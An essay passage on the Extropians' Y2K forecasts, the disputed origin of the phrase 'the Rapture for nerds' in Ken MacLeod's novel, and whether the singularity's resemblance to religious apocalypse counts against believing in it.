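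Mark's mistake was mostly about how people would behave, another example of Saffo's human bug. He expected private companies in the West to fix 90% of their systems, but still predicted chaos, partly because he thought riots were "pretty much inevitable around the millenium anyway" [sic]. Another member, Billy Brown, objected that people wouldn't just sit and watch civilisation collapse. "That's half the problem," Mark replied. He said people who lived on government payments would start looting when the money stopped, and then nobody would go into a riot zone to repair a computer.

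This story is weak because it needs five things to happen in turn: payments stop, riots follow, the police lose control, martial law drags on, and armed groups start fighting. If each step had an even chance once the one before it had happened, the probability of the whole sequence would be about 3%. An unsigned reply to Brown was more careful. Its writer thought that systems could fail too badly for anyone to repair, but expected this in the West only on a small scale, in scattered areas.

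A week later Peter McCluskey guessed that about 50 million Americans would each withdraw about $1,000 in December, or $50 billion altogether, and that the banks could manage it. Mark had written that the Middle East was "almost as doomed as Asia", and More had asked for evidence. McCluskey looked at the price of oil futures, which are contracts to buy or sell oil at a later date. If traders had expected the supply to fail in January 2000, they would have bid up the price of oil for delivery then, and they hadn't. The traders could have been wrong, but unlike anyone posting on the list, they stood to lose money if they were.

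McCluskey also teased More for advising long-term investors to keep their shares, a view he said was common mainly near the top of a market. The Nasdaq index, made up mostly of technology shares, peaked thirteen months later and then lost more than three-quarters of its value.

### Yudkowsky's posts

Yudkowsky wrote little about Y2K. On the day of More's exchange with Mark, Yudkowsky joined a thread called "Y2K silliness" and argued only that all the ex-soldiers in the United States would be no match for one aircraft carrier. He made no forecast there about computers.

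Yudkowsky (1999) used Y2K as an example in a July 1999 discussion of why we see no sign of other civilisations in the universe. He suggested that the most plausible explanation was that civilisations destroy themselves. He argued that each advance in technology helps attackers more than defenders, makes destruction cheaper, and makes it easier to cause mass destruction by accident. He said the pattern held "from nuclear weapons, to biological warefare, to the Y2K crash, to nanotechnology" [sic], and that one person with a basement laboratory would eventually be able to blow up the planet.

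Y2K fits poorly in this series, and only as an example of an accident. It had no attacker, and people could find and repair the fault before it did much damage. Yudkowsky wrote of "the Y2K crash" as if it were certain to come. The argument loses very little without Y2K, since nuclear weapons are a much better example. The argument doesn't mention AI, but it resembles his reason for wanting a superintelligence quickly. He had told den Otter the previous September that the world was so unstable that it would end in nuclear war, nanotechnological war, or a singularity.

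By December the list had a thread called "millenial madness" [sic]. One member was thinking of taking a bus to Amsterdam in case the power failed in the cold north. Sandberg joked about the reliability of the Swedish grid, which had just left around 100,000 buildings without power in a snowstorm, then seriously asked how people could avoid depending on fragile technology. Yudkowsky copied out a long passage about mutant locusts and hail the size of Cadillacs from the Book of the SubGenius, the scripture of a joke religion. He added "Repaint! Repaint! And thin no more!" and signed himself "Sane Prophet of Doom", evidently aware of how he sounded to other people.

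Three weeks later he was serious. On the afternoon of 31 December, when midnight had already passed in much of the world, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *This magic millennium* that America would apparently pass safely "through the fires of Y2K". He said that when the lights stayed on, "the cloud of doom will be lifted", and people would be free to enter "humanity's last and most magical millennium". He added that there would never be another moment like it in what remained of human history. Lee March replied, "Very, very well said."

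The message shows that the date moved him. He had felt some dread about Y2K, or at least thought that others did, and the next day he published his *Singularitarian Principles*, perhaps choosing the date for its symbolism. But he gave no reason in the message for expecting a singularity, and he had believed in one since at least 1996. The word "last" suggests that this belief coloured how he saw the new year, since someone who already expects the human era to end soon will naturally think of the next millennium as humanity's last.

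His forecasts also weren't tied to the year 2000. In a March 1999 message that den Otter quotes, he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself to superintelligence and 2006 as the most optimistic date for his own project. He gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. The rest of the list apparently didn't tie its forecasts to 2000 either. Burch wrote in *Extropian Campfire Tales* in September 1999 that even the most wildly optimistic members didn't expect a singularity "for some years yet". As the Extropy Institute's vice president, Burch may have wanted the group to look sober, but any member who expected a singularity in January could have corrected him.

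Members had already discussed the difference between a date and a mood in 1996. Chris Hind predicted that year that things would get stranger as the millennium approached and that rationality would then triumph. Sandberg (1996) doubted that the year 2000 was the real danger. He worried more about the "millennial meme", the general expectation of an end, which does not end on a particular date.

### Tim May on his hilltop

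Some Extropians, including Finney, were also cypherpunks, who wanted to protect privacy with strong cryptography. Tim May, a retired Silicon Valley engineer who co-founded the cypherpunks, prepared for Y2K far more thoroughly than most people. Time magazine reported that he was in the hills of Corralitos, California, ordering gold coins and bulk food and adding to his gun collection in case of a famine.

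May told Brown (1998), in *Millennium bugging out*, "I don't know how likely it is to happen," but he thought it reasonable to spend "five or 10 grand" and then ride it out at home. In January 1999 he told the cypherpunks' list that he had a well and 730 gallons of water storage, in two 200-gallon bags and six 55-gallon barrels. His reasoning was the same as that of the Extropian with the $40 bill, but spending $10,000 is justified only if the disaster is more likely or more severe.

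May also argued that hoarders would help everyone else. In a newsgroup message of February 1999, collected by Shay, he compared a country where most people kept a month's food and medicine at home with one where they relied on eating at Burger King. The first country would have shorter relief lines in an emergency. This is right if people buy early enough for factories to restock the shops, but not if they all wait until December. May didn't much care whether the buying caused a panic, because "the prepared will still be prepared". Peter de Jager had a better objection, though it was to people who left their jobs for the hills. He told Brown that if enough of them did so, nobody would be left to keep industry going, and those who had fled would claim to have been right.

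In these messages May worried about food, water, heat and power, and didn't mention superintelligence. He and More moved in neighbouring circles but viewed that New Year's Eve very differently. May's posts to the cypherpunks are a poor sample of his opinions, because he did most of his writing on newsgroups about Y2K and survivalism. He told the cypherpunks they were getting "the barest glimpse of the issues".

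### After midnight

Ben Best, a cryonics advocate who repaired Y2K faults at a Canadian bank, made the frankest admission of error. "I must acknowledge that I was SPECTACULARLY WRONG," he wrote in February 2000, after months of reading about Y2K and warning everyone he could reach. He was relieved, since a disaster could have ruined cryonics too, but ashamed of misleading people who trusted him. He blamed his distrust of authority, the weight he gave to consultants who profited from the repairs, and a lifelong tendency to worry, having grown up believing that nuclear war was inevitable.

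Best refused to congratulate the journalists who had called Y2K a hoax without understanding computers, because winning a bet doesn't make a gambler shrewd. He also faulted himself, writing that if understanding a subject doesn't reduce your mistakes, you have misunderstood something.

The same month, members of the Extropians' list discussed whether predictions of the end would now die out. Joseph Sterlynne thought they would not, because religions had revised such predictions many times. He mentioned the Millerites, an American sect that expected the end in 1843 and then in 1844. Spike Jones explained that William Miller had counted 2,300 years from 457 BC and got 1843 by subtracting 457 from 2,300. But the calendar has no year 0, so the count ends in 1844.

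Sterlynne then turned to his own side. He admitted that the singularity had many of the qualities of a classic apocalypse, and that its believers, like believers in all the others, insisted that this time it would really happen. "But we probably really are right," he wrote. "At the very least we have a chance of being right." The second sentence claims much less than the first. A Millerite could have written both, as Sterlynne seems to have realised, and his message gives no argument that distinguishes his belief from a Millerite's.

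Others were more relaxed about the likeness. Rick Strongitharm had grown up in a community that tried to hasten the Rapture by preaching to the last unreached tribes. He now felt rather silly about it, but still thought many of its members honourable and brave. "They only have to be right once," he added. Calvin (2000), in *No end of Apocalypses?*, called Y2K a "non-event" and suggested that such stories survive because disaster sells news and wins elections, some people would like to start afresh, and watching for danger helps us stay alive. He thought the problem comes when people can't tell an immediate danger from a possible one. He ended his message with "Surely Singularity is the Apocalypse", since it would end the world as we know it.

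In October 2001 Steve Nichols attacked the singularity debate as being on a par with "the milleniumists and Y2K thing" [sic], except that the singularity's date could move, which gave believers "more squirming room when it fails to happen". Harvey Newstrom, a security consultant on the Extropy Institute's board, answered only the part about Y2K. He said he had tested systems himself, found many failures, and seen large institutions with massive problems publicly deny having any. He thought the world had been lucky that the date fell on a weekend.

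Newstrom witnessed some of this, and the Senate committee also suspected that companies were hiding failures. But he named no institution, and his claim that Y2K had been "a major disaster" goes too far, since failures that nobody outside the computer department noticed can't have been major. He also didn't answer Nichols's better point, which was that Y2K had a fixed date, so everyone could see when the worst forecasts had failed, while a forecast of a singularity with no date can't fail in that way.

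### Whether anyone changed their mind about the singularity

No one on either list is known to have revised a view of the singularity because of Y2K. Best changed his mind about Y2K but wrote as if his hopes for a longer life were unaffected. Sandberg came closest to a concession about the singularity in October 2000, when he admitted that there was "an awful amount of badly thought out fluff" on the subject, some of it his own. He was responding to an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, not to the uneventful New Year.

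The apocalyptic jokes continued. In August 2000 den Otter was using the slogan "The Singularity is coming, and NO FLESH SHALL BE SPARED!", and liked that it could mean either extinction or uploading. In May 2001 members were discussing the singularity under the heading "Repent, for the End of the World is near", and one proposed that they get on with "preparing the way".

The members had some excuse for not reconsidering. A quiet New Year was a reason to trust alarmed programmers less, but it was not evidence about how fast hardware would improve or whether a machine could redesign itself. The archive would also not show many of the people who did reconsider, because someone who decided in January 2000 that the singularity was another false alarm could leave the list without announcing it.

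## Where "the Rapture for nerds" came from

The Extropians made apocalyptic jokes about themselves, but the joke outsiders remember is "the Rapture for nerds", from a novel by Ken MacLeod. People usually misquote it as "the Rapture of the nerds", credit it to MacLeod, and take it to mean that the singularity is a religious fantasy for people who like computers. MacLeod denies having coined the phrase, and in his novel the nerds' Rapture actually happens.

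### The line in the novel

MacLeod is a Scottish novelist who had worked as a programmer and been a Trotskyist activist. *The Cassini Division* is set in the 24th century, long after a group of people uploaded themselves into computers and founded their own civilisation on Jupiter. The Publishers Weekly reviewer describes these posthumans as godlike and possibly insane. Ordinary humans are still recovering from a nearly disastrous clash with them.

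The main character, Ellen May Ngwethu, is an officer in the Cassini Division, the force that guards Earth against the posthumans. According to HILOBROW's *Diamond Age 75 (53)*, a short essay on the novel, the Division is planning to strike first at an enemy whose goals it cannot understand. Ellen May makes the "Rapture for nerds" joke about this enemy, whose existence she accepts. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), an online discussion with those two novelists, a reader named Jef Poskanzer recalled the joke and described her as "mocking the Outwarders", the novel's name for the posthumans.

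Damien Sullivan made much the same point to a science-fiction newsgroup in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?* (Sullivan, 2005). He wrote that people quoted the line as a put-down, although the novel's plot proves the uploaders correct. Their Rapture takes place, and they are still conscious after it, not "zombie programs" that imitate people without feeling anything. Peter Tillman replied that they were conscious only until Ellen May "zapped them".

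Sullivan complicated his own point by adding that the people who first uploaded themselves had gone mad and fallen into Jupiter, and that the posthumans Ellen May attacked were their newly sane descendants. Danny Reviews' *The Cassini Division* notes that even these "fast folk" keep some continuity with their human past. Uploading therefore worked, as the original nerds had believed it would, but it did not save them.

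MacLeod took Ellen May's side, at least in ethics. In a 2000 *Locus* interview, "Morality, Mortality, Mentality", he recalled someone calling her "the most evil protagonist in the universe" because she has no qualms about wiping out whole non-human races. He disagreed and shared her belief that human beings are their own moral arbiters, so nothing is good except what is good for us. On that view, the uploads could be fully conscious and still have no moral claim on her.

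The statistician Cosma Shalizi loved the book but had no idea whether its heroine was the saviour of the human race, the biggest mass murderer in history, or both. His review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* (Shalizi, 1999), also shows how quickly the phrase came to be used outside the story. He put it in brackets after "the Singularity", as though it were another name for the idea.

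### Who coined it

In September 2012 Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross were taking questions about their new novel, *The Rapture of the Nerds*, on the WELL, a long-running online community. A reader named Rick Brown was sure he had recently seen the title as a throwaway line in another book, perhaps one of Stross's. Poskanzer suggested *The Cassini Division*, where MacLeod had used it "approximately". The next morning Brown returned with a passage from *The New York Times* in which MacLeod described the singularity as the Rapture of the nerds, and took it as confirmation.

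Five minutes later, Stross wrote that MacLeod said he had got the phrase from elsewhere, but Stross couldn't remember where. He promised to ask again, though he warned that he usually met MacLeod in a pub and might forget the answer again by the next day.

Stross knew MacLeod well, so he is a good witness to what MacLeod had told him, but he had helped to spread the mistake himself. In an interview quoted by Canavan (2008), he spoke of "what author Ken McLeod dubbed 'the rapture of the nerds'". Doctorow had also helped to spread it. His novel with Stross grew out of two earlier stories, and in a note to the second, headed *Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)* on his website, he wrote, correctly, that they had "nicked" the title from MacLeod, who had himself taken it from elsewhere.

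MacLeod had already corrected the attribution in *Science fiction and politics*, a Velcro City interview that discusses his 2007 novel *The Execution Channel*. When the interviewer said that he was credited with coining "rapture of the nerds", MacLeod answered that someone else had coined "that specific phrase".

The usual credit is therefore wrong, but the coiner is unknown, and no one has found a dated use of the exact words from before the novel. MacLeod's denial and Stross's both concern the version with "of", so "for nerds" may be MacLeod's own variation on something he had heard. The newspaper passage that Brown found changed the wording and presented a fictional soldier's insult as the author's description of a real idea.

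More than one person could easily have thought of the joke by connecting the Rapture with some people's hope of being uploaded. The Rapture was already familiar from American bumper stickers reading "In the event of the Rapture, this car will be driverless", which Williams mentioned at the start of his June 1999 review in *Red Herring*, a technology business magazine.

### The Extropians got there too

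Williams was reviewing Alex Heard's book on end-time America together with new books by Hans Moravec and Stewart Brand. He reported that Extropians expected fast-growing technologies to make life "quite strange" by the 2030s and jokingly called this "the technorapture". They were counting on surgery, genetic engineering, nanotechnology (molecular-scale machinery) and uploading.

The first American edition of *The Cassini Division* came out that same year. An Extropian in California could have read the British edition, but there are signs that the group already had a version of the joke. Anders Sandberg, the Swedish member who had worried about transhumanism's image, kept a website with a page on the subject, Transhuman Page's *The Singularity*. It opens with an entry from the *Godling's Glossary*, a comic dictionary by "David Victor de Transend":

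> Singularity, The. The Techno-Rapture.

The entry then describes a black hole in the Extropian worldview, with gravity so intense that no light can be shed on what lies beyond it. This mocks Vinge's claim that nobody can see past the singularity, and people who talk at length about what they say is unknowable.

The glossary existed by 2 December 1996, when Yudkowsky quoted its definition of a transhuman as a human staring into a magnifying glass. This doesn't quite prove that the Extropians had the Rapture joke before MacLeod's novel. The singularity entry could be a later addition, and Sandberg's undated page also links to Robin Hanson's 1998 discussion of Vinge. An earlier date is still likely, because a comic glossary for Extropians would hardly have left out the singularity.

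Some members no longer found the likeness funny. Yudkowsky's message was part of a thread called "Singularity-worship", which had started with an argument about the cost of reviving people frozen by cryonics companies. Yudkowsky had said the question was pointless because revival would come after the Singularity, when all costs would be "effectively zero". A critic replied, "There is no heaven, there will be no Singularity," and said that a wonderful posthuman future would take critical thinking and hard work. Another complaint in the thread was that the concept had all the marks of an idea that leads to "cultishness, and passivity".

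Yudkowsky wrote that he could see why his view looked like "religious ecstasy" to the others. He said it came from reading Douglas Hofstadter and from his own attempts to design software, not from the tradition of the Apocalypse. Hofstadter's work had taught him how hard it is to comprehend someone smarter than oneself. He also rejected the charge of passivity, since he wanted people to create smarter minds as soon as possible and let those minds handle everything else.

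His answer is fair about his own plans, since he intended to work very hard, but it doesn't address the complaint about everyone else's. If smarter minds will solve every later problem in seconds, as he wrote, nobody has a reason to work on those problems now, and he had just used this argument to try to end a discussion. He also dismissed all objections to the singularity as products of a "merely human mind", although his arguments for it were too.

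Williams, writing for investors and engineers, didn't think the joke settled anything. He couldn't take the Extropians as seriously as they took themselves, but he guessed that "Extropianism Lite" might be in fashion within ten years, just as body piercing had spread from punks to shopping malls. He thought that for many people the singularity corresponded directly to a human instinct for religion and apocalypse. He was also amused by the "swarms of smart people" online who tried to imagine things and then declared them unimaginable.

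Moravec's new book, *Robot*, impressed Williams much more. It describes companies run by robots that leave the earth and turn the matter around them into computers, until only vast "Minds" remain. These Minds occasionally take an interest in the human past and replay all of it in full detail, so that everyone who ever lived lives again, which resembles the religious belief in the resurrection of the dead. Moravec argued that we are probably in such a replay now. Williams wrote that the Extropians seemed almost conservative by comparison.

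### Two sympathetic critics

Others who took the singularity seriously compared it with religion in earnest. In 1998 the novelist David Brin, commenting on Vinge's idea at Hanson's invitation, called it a worthy addition to a long tradition of thinking about human transcendence. For most of history, he wrote, people had hoped to reach a higher state through prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline. More recently some had hoped to reach it through knowledge and skill, which he called "techno-transcendentalism".

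Brin's examples include Marxists and Freudians, who thought that the right theory of society or the mind would make people happier, and eugenics enthusiasts. Others had expected nuclear power to make energy too cheap to meter, or had placed their hopes in space colonies. The latest believed that encrypting every message would bring perfect freedom, a fair description of some of the cypherpunks. Brin noticed that such dreams often came with contempt for ordinary society, which he said was often unkind to "bright philosophers, or nerds". He wrote this in the year that MacLeod's novel appeared, though nothing suggests that either man got the word "nerds" from the other.

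Brin then said he believed a singularity was highly likely. "The alternative is simply too awful to accept," he explained. He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading to smaller and smaller groups, so either sanity and wisdom would have to grow quickly or everyone was doomed.

This is a good reason to want people to become wiser, but it isn't evidence that they will, because a terrible alternative doesn't make the good outcome more probable. Brin had just described a long line of bright people who believed in transcendence because they wanted it, and he then did the same. His hope was conditional, though. He thought a civilisation that took its suspicion of authority too far might break apart first, and that science and democracy depend on people being able to hold one another to account.

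Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who had published a book about the singularity, *The Spike*, in 1997, used the word Rapture itself in his contribution to the same discussion. He called the prediction "profoundly suspect" because people had heard such things before in religious revelations of "End Time and Rapture". He wondered whether it was a cargo-cult delusion, and regretted that the timing fell so close to the dates favoured by the superstitious. He still expected the singularity to happen, but not within the next decade.

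Broderick also passed on an argument of Sandberg's that is more precise than any of the jokes. Sandberg had distinguished three things that people meant by the singularity:

- **The Transcension:** people become something completely different and unknowable, by augmenting themselves or by uploading.
- **The Inflexion Point:** progress reaches its greatest speed and then begins to slow.
- **The Wall, or Prediction Horizon:** the date after which people today can't understand much of what is going on.

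Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous idea because it was so overwhelming. It could tempt people to worship, which an inflexion point would not. People tended to end discussions by saying that nobody could predict anything about the world after the singularity, much as a believer might say "It is the Will of God". The idea also made people feel helpless before something they took to be inevitable.

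The movement had already heard the comparison MacLeod's heroine made. Its members had joked that the singularity was like the Rapture and complained that it was like a cult, and Sandberg had worked out which version of the idea invited the comparison.

### How the joke narrowed

MacLeod used "Rapture" again in *Newton's Wake* (2004), in which Europe and the United States go to war and, within minutes, weak AIs on the American side improve themselves until they far surpass humans. According to coalescent's review, *Macleod's Wake*, the characters later call this the Hard Rapture. MacLeod could thus still use the word for something mainly dangerous, since this Rapture is a military disaster and nobody in the war set out to find eternal life.

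Other people were coming to use the word for something more specific. Sullivan's newsgroup post of 2005 was a response to readers who were tired of singularity stories, and he asked them which singularity they were tired of. He set out several meanings, starting with the most extreme:

1. In the "Technorapture", intelligence or technology grows exponentially over a few hours, and everybody on earth ends up uploaded. They may then vanish from the physical universe.
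2. In a looser sense, the singularity is any future with advanced nanotechnology, where people can copy almost everything, including minds, and no longer age or go short of anything.
3. In Vinge's original sense, minds learn to increase their own intelligence, and the smarter ones do it faster.
4. At the root is a storyteller's difficulty. Vinge once proposed a sequel about a human with greatly enhanced intelligence, and the editor John W. Campbell turned it down with the words "You can't tell this story, and neither can anyone else."

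Six years earlier, Williams had used "technorapture" for everything that might make life strange by the 2030s. Sullivan used it only for the sudden mass upload, which he thought people could reasonably reject. His main example was Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), whose characters skip ahead in suspended animation and find that the rest of humanity has gone, though he noted that Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* had used the image earlier. According to SF Encyclopedia, Vinge's novel only implies a singularity. Sullivan reminded his readers that the disappearance was a plot device, since Vinge needed an empty earth, and it was never part of the forecast in Vinge's 1993 paper.

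Sullivan also doubted Vinge's original idea of a runaway because, as with Good's argument, each improvement might take more intelligence than the one before. Mocking the Technorapture does not address the weaker claim that people will become more intelligent at all, which Sullivan found much harder to dismiss because parents might one day select embryos for intelligence.

Stross complained about the same shift in the interview that Canavan quotes. He said that a lot of "extra cruft" had quickly built up around Vinge's idea, which many writers had misunderstood, and that the singularity had become "magic pixie dust that could do anything" and a stand-in for the rapture of the nerds. He treated the Rapture as something other writers had added to the singularity, whereas Shalizi had equated the two in 1999.

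Some critics would put Stross among the people who added it. His novel *Accelerando* (2005) has uploaded characters who die and are reborn, and machines that take the solar system apart and rebuild it as one enormous computer. *There and Back Again*, an article on transhumanism in science fiction and popular science, argues that science fiction rejected promises of uploading and technological immortality in the 1980s but took them up again in the twenty-first century. According to the article, *Accelerando* and Doctorow's *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* make such ideas seem normal, and so encourage people to believe in them.

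That may be so, and Stross's own scepticism doesn't refute it, because readers can mistake satire for sincerity. But it is a claim about what readers believe, so only evidence about readers could establish it. There is a little evidence against it from Sullivan's newsgroup, where by 2005 some of the keenest readers of these books were asking for stories without a singularity.

The phrase never came to refer only to uploading. In 2008 the American writer and law professor Richard Dooling used a version of it as the title of a much broader book, *Rapture for the Geeks: When AI Outsmarts IQ*, an alarming account of machines overtaking human intelligence that also covers older dangers such as nuclear weapons.

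Doctorow and Stross kept closer to the religious Rapture but reversed who gets left behind. Their novel grew out of two stories. In the second, published online in January 2006, a "cloudmind" has abandoned humanity in an event called the Geek Rapture. The people left behind in America are the evangelicals, who had spent their lives waiting to organise the search for tinned food in the ruins of civilisation. They live in sealed houses because a colony of ants has eaten nearly everything else, and they are delighted because the ruins give them "plenty to rail against". The finished novel follows Huw, who hates new technology and has to serve on a jury that decides which inventions to release on earth.

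Doctorow and Stross were more sympathetic to believers in the singularity than their book's title suggests. In a discussion on the WELL, Doctorow described the book's attitude as "measured ambivalence, rather than raw contempt", and said that parts of the singularity story excited him as much as they excited its keenest promoters. Stross wrote that he would find it "kind of cool" if everyone went "uploading up to AI heaven" tomorrow. He described himself as "a skeptic, not a hater", but not as an optimist.

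Ellen May had made the joke about beings she thought might destroy the human race. In the same conversation Jon Lebkowsky, one of the hosts, brought up the common fear that a superintelligence would notice how frail humans are and "stomp us like bugs". He then said he didn't see how anyone could upload a mind, because even a perfect copy would not preserve the original person. Stross replied by recommending Moravec's *Mind Children* for its thought experiment about how uploading might work.

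## Whether resemblance to religion counts against the singularity

People who repeat "the Rapture for nerds" often mean it as a reason for disbelief, and not only as a joke. Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. The singularity has the structure of the Rapture. It is imminent, it abolishes death, it transforms the body, and nobody can see beyond it.
2. Beliefs with that structure usually come from wishes, not evidence.
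3. Past predictions with that structure failed.
4. The singularity therefore deserves little credence.

This argument is about probabilities, so a few exceptions wouldn't refute it. Someone who doubts that people believe in the singularity because they wish for it could still give weight to the record of failed predictions. But both points depend on the resemblance to religion, which is much closer for some versions of the singularity than for others. It also matters whether we are judging the claim that the singularity will come soon, that it will bring salvation, or that it will be dangerous.

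### How close the resemblance is

The day before one predicted date for Christ's return, the American religious magazine First Things published *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common*, which asked whether the singularity was "merely a materialist version of the Rapture". Believers expect each to happen at a specific moment, and both beliefs rest on hope for things unseen. A later First Things column, *The Materialists’ Rapture*, added that both events would defeat death and end suffering, and that Kurzweil's "non biological bodies" resemble the glorified bodies that raptured Christians expect.

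Some of these parallels are weak, since an eclipse also happens at a specific moment. The theologian Ronald Cole-Turner made a more careful comparison between Kurzweil and Hal Lindsey, the evangelical author of the bestseller *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970). Lindsey thought the end could come within about forty years of Israel's founding in 1948. He expected the Rapture to begin seven years of tribulation, followed by a thousand years of peace in which even reptiles would stop eating meat. Christ would then take apart the atoms of the galaxy and reassemble them as a new heaven and earth.

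Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, with the singularity at the end of the fifth. In the sixth, intelligence spreads outward, reorganising matter for computation, until the whole universe is intelligent. Cole-Turner pointed out that both men expect the great changes to begin within a generation and to come in distinct stages, in an order that people can know in advance.

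In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci found that ancient apocalypses and the writings of Moravec and Kurzweil share an outlook with four elements. In both, the world is divided in two, people feel alienated in it, a transcendent new world will end the division, and its inhabitants will need purified bodies. In *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), Thelot draws on an earlier article by Geraci to describe a similar dream, in which technology mends a broken world, a mortal body and a limited mind.

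Geraci held that the technologists borrowed this outlook directly from Judaism and Christianity. Borrowing is harder to show than resemblance, because people who have never read the Book of Revelation also want to avoid death. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, collected similar hopes from many cultures in *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In one Buddhist scripture, people in the age of the coming Buddha live for thousands of years, marry at 500 on average, and get whatever they need from wishing trees. If such hopes appear in nearly every culture, engineers could have arrived at them without borrowing from Christianity. That makes Geraci's claim weaker, but it also gives more reason to suspect that the hopes come from wishful thinking.

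The likeness also depends on which version of the singularity we consider. Kurzweil's resembles the Rapture far more than the bare claim that a superintelligence might destroy us does.

| | Lindsey's Rapture and after | Kurzweil's singularity | The danger claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Within about 40 years of 1948 | 2045 | None required |
| Cause | God | Accelerating technology | Machines that people choose to build |
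| What people can do | Save souls | Live long enough to benefit | Build the machines safely, or not build them |
| Death | Ends for believers | Ends for those who merge with machines | May come to everyone at once |
| Afterwards | Described in detail | Described in detail | Perhaps no people |

The Rapture and the singularity would have very different causes. Kurzweil proposes a physical mechanism, which researchers can investigate by measuring whether computers keep improving and asking whether a machine could do what a brain does. Lindsey could not have used any measurement to find out whether Christ would loosen the atoms of the galaxy. A proposed mechanism can still be wrong, and eternal life would require far more than better computers.

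Human choice is a less clear difference between the two stories. Engineers have to build a superintelligence, so in principle they could decide not to. But Hughes observed that most singularitarians wrote as though nobody could stop the process, and Kurzweil insisted that his trends had continued through wars, plagues and depressions. People who warn of the danger have more reason to stress choice, since a warning is useless if nobody can act on it.

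The largest difference between the singularity and religious prophecy is the possibility that a machine will kill everyone. Hughes found that few religions have foretold an end with nothing good after it. Even in the Norse story of Ragnarök, where gods and humans are defeated and fire destroys the earth, a new earth rises and a few survivors live on it in peace. The idea of an end without redemption became popular only in more secular times, especially after the invention of nuclear weapons.

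People with that fear also behave differently from believers, since a Christian who expects the Rapture does not campaign to prevent it. The historian Thomas Moynihan made this point in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* (February 2024). In a passage that the blog New Savanna (2024) reprints, he called the comparison with old apocalyptic beliefs "trite" by now and stressed that people concerned with AI safety "emphatically want to avert" the outcome they predict. But he thought people had missed a deeper and more specifically Christian link.

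Vinge's "opaque wall", the idea that nobody can see beyond the singularity, has no counterpart in Lindsey, who told his readers what would happen after the events he prophesied, down to the diet of the animals. Kurzweil described the world after the singularity in nearly as much detail. Vinge is closer to the pastor Rick Warren, who wrote that our brains cannot handle the wonder of heaven.

Critics can also make the resemblance look closer by their choice of words. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) describes the machines that SpaceX's pitch to investors relies on as "inorganic, sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings". A machine with those powers would be a god, but Good's definition requires only that a machine surpass people at intellectual work, and a chess program can beat a grandmaster without being omniscient. Similar wording could make even a pension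 fund sound religious, because it promises rest after years of work to those who kept up their contributions.

Believers sometimes choose religious language themselves. The Social Science Research Council's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes a "creedal note" in the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's manifesto, which repeats "We believe in evolution". According to Hughes, most singularitarians angrily reject the comparison to religion, but Kurzweil printed a photograph of himself holding a sign reading "The Singularity Is Near", like a street prophet in a cartoon. The futurist John Smart openly likens his forecast of a global mind to the writings of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who expected humanity to eventually unite with God.

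### When the origin of a belief matters

In 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special report on the singularity. Its introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, traced belief in the singularity to the old wish to escape death. It argued that someone obsessed with dying would not care about a conscious computer 400 years from now, and would want one within 25 years at most. It gave "Because we all know it's wrong" as the reason a mere journalist should doubt Kurzweil's conclusion that some people now alive will live indefinitely.

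If that were the whole case, it would commit the genetic fallacy, which is to judge a claim true or false by where the belief came from. Suppose a woman sees a doctor because she dreamed she had a tumour. The dream isn't evidence of a tumour, but it doesn't make the doctor's scan any less reliable. Similarly, uploading might be possible even if a man believes in it because he is terrified of death.

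IEEE Spectrum also had better arguments, which don't depend on anyone's motives. Its writer thought that believers underestimated the complexity of the brain, and that researchers knew almost nothing about how it produces consciousness. Among the magazine's experts, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were all confident that a machine would one day be conscious, but they doubted that uploading would arrive in time to save anyone then alive. The introduction also acknowledged that some versions of the singularity "dispense with the life-everlasting stuff", so its explanation that belief comes from the fear of death doesn't apply to those versions.

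Still, the origin of a belief matters a great deal when the belief is our evidence. Most people can't check claims about machine intelligence for themselves, so they rely on those who seem to know. An expert's word is useful evidence only if the expert would be less likely to give it were the claim false. Learning that an expert would say the same thing either way doesn't show that the claim is false, but it removes the expert's word as a reason to believe it. If we had no other evidence, our confidence should return to what it was before we heard the expert, which may be much lower.

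Elon Musk has forecast, for example, that "Money won't matter in 2036." In *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, Kahn (2026) describes taking this seriously at first, because Musk is so successful and has access to leading laboratories. Kahn then decided that it was a preacher's vision, not an economic prediction, with the message that the millennium is coming and the congregation should hand over its money now. This comparison is a sound reason to give Musk's word less weight, since he sells AI, cars and space flights and gains from the forecast whether or not it is true. But we would need an argument about economics to conclude that money will still matter in 2036.

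Kahn is less convincing about Nick Bostrom. Kahn calls Bostrom's 2003 paper on whether we live in a computer simulation the launch of a religion, because it discusses godlike simulators and a possible afterlife. But in the passage Kahn quotes, Bostrom argues only that we are almost certainly in a simulation if advanced civilisations run enormous numbers of simulations of their ancestors. Kahn also disputes that condition, remarking that billions of people have never met anyone who wanted to run such a simulation. Whether or not this objection succeeds, it addresses Bostrom's argument, and calling the paper religious does not strengthen it.

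James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, proposed a different motive in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025). He called talk of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". Company leaders, he argued, make themselves indispensable by warning of catastrophe, justify unlimited spending by racing to build the machine, and escape democratic control by claiming that only they are responsible enough to build it.

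This is a fair reason to distrust the heads of AI companies when they describe their own importance. It explains much less about Good or Vinge, who had no AI company to promote. It also fits poorly with Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives" and insisted that this was not a marketing stunt. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, reports that some people suspected a stunt anyway, because destructive power is exciting and hardly anyone trusts the industry.

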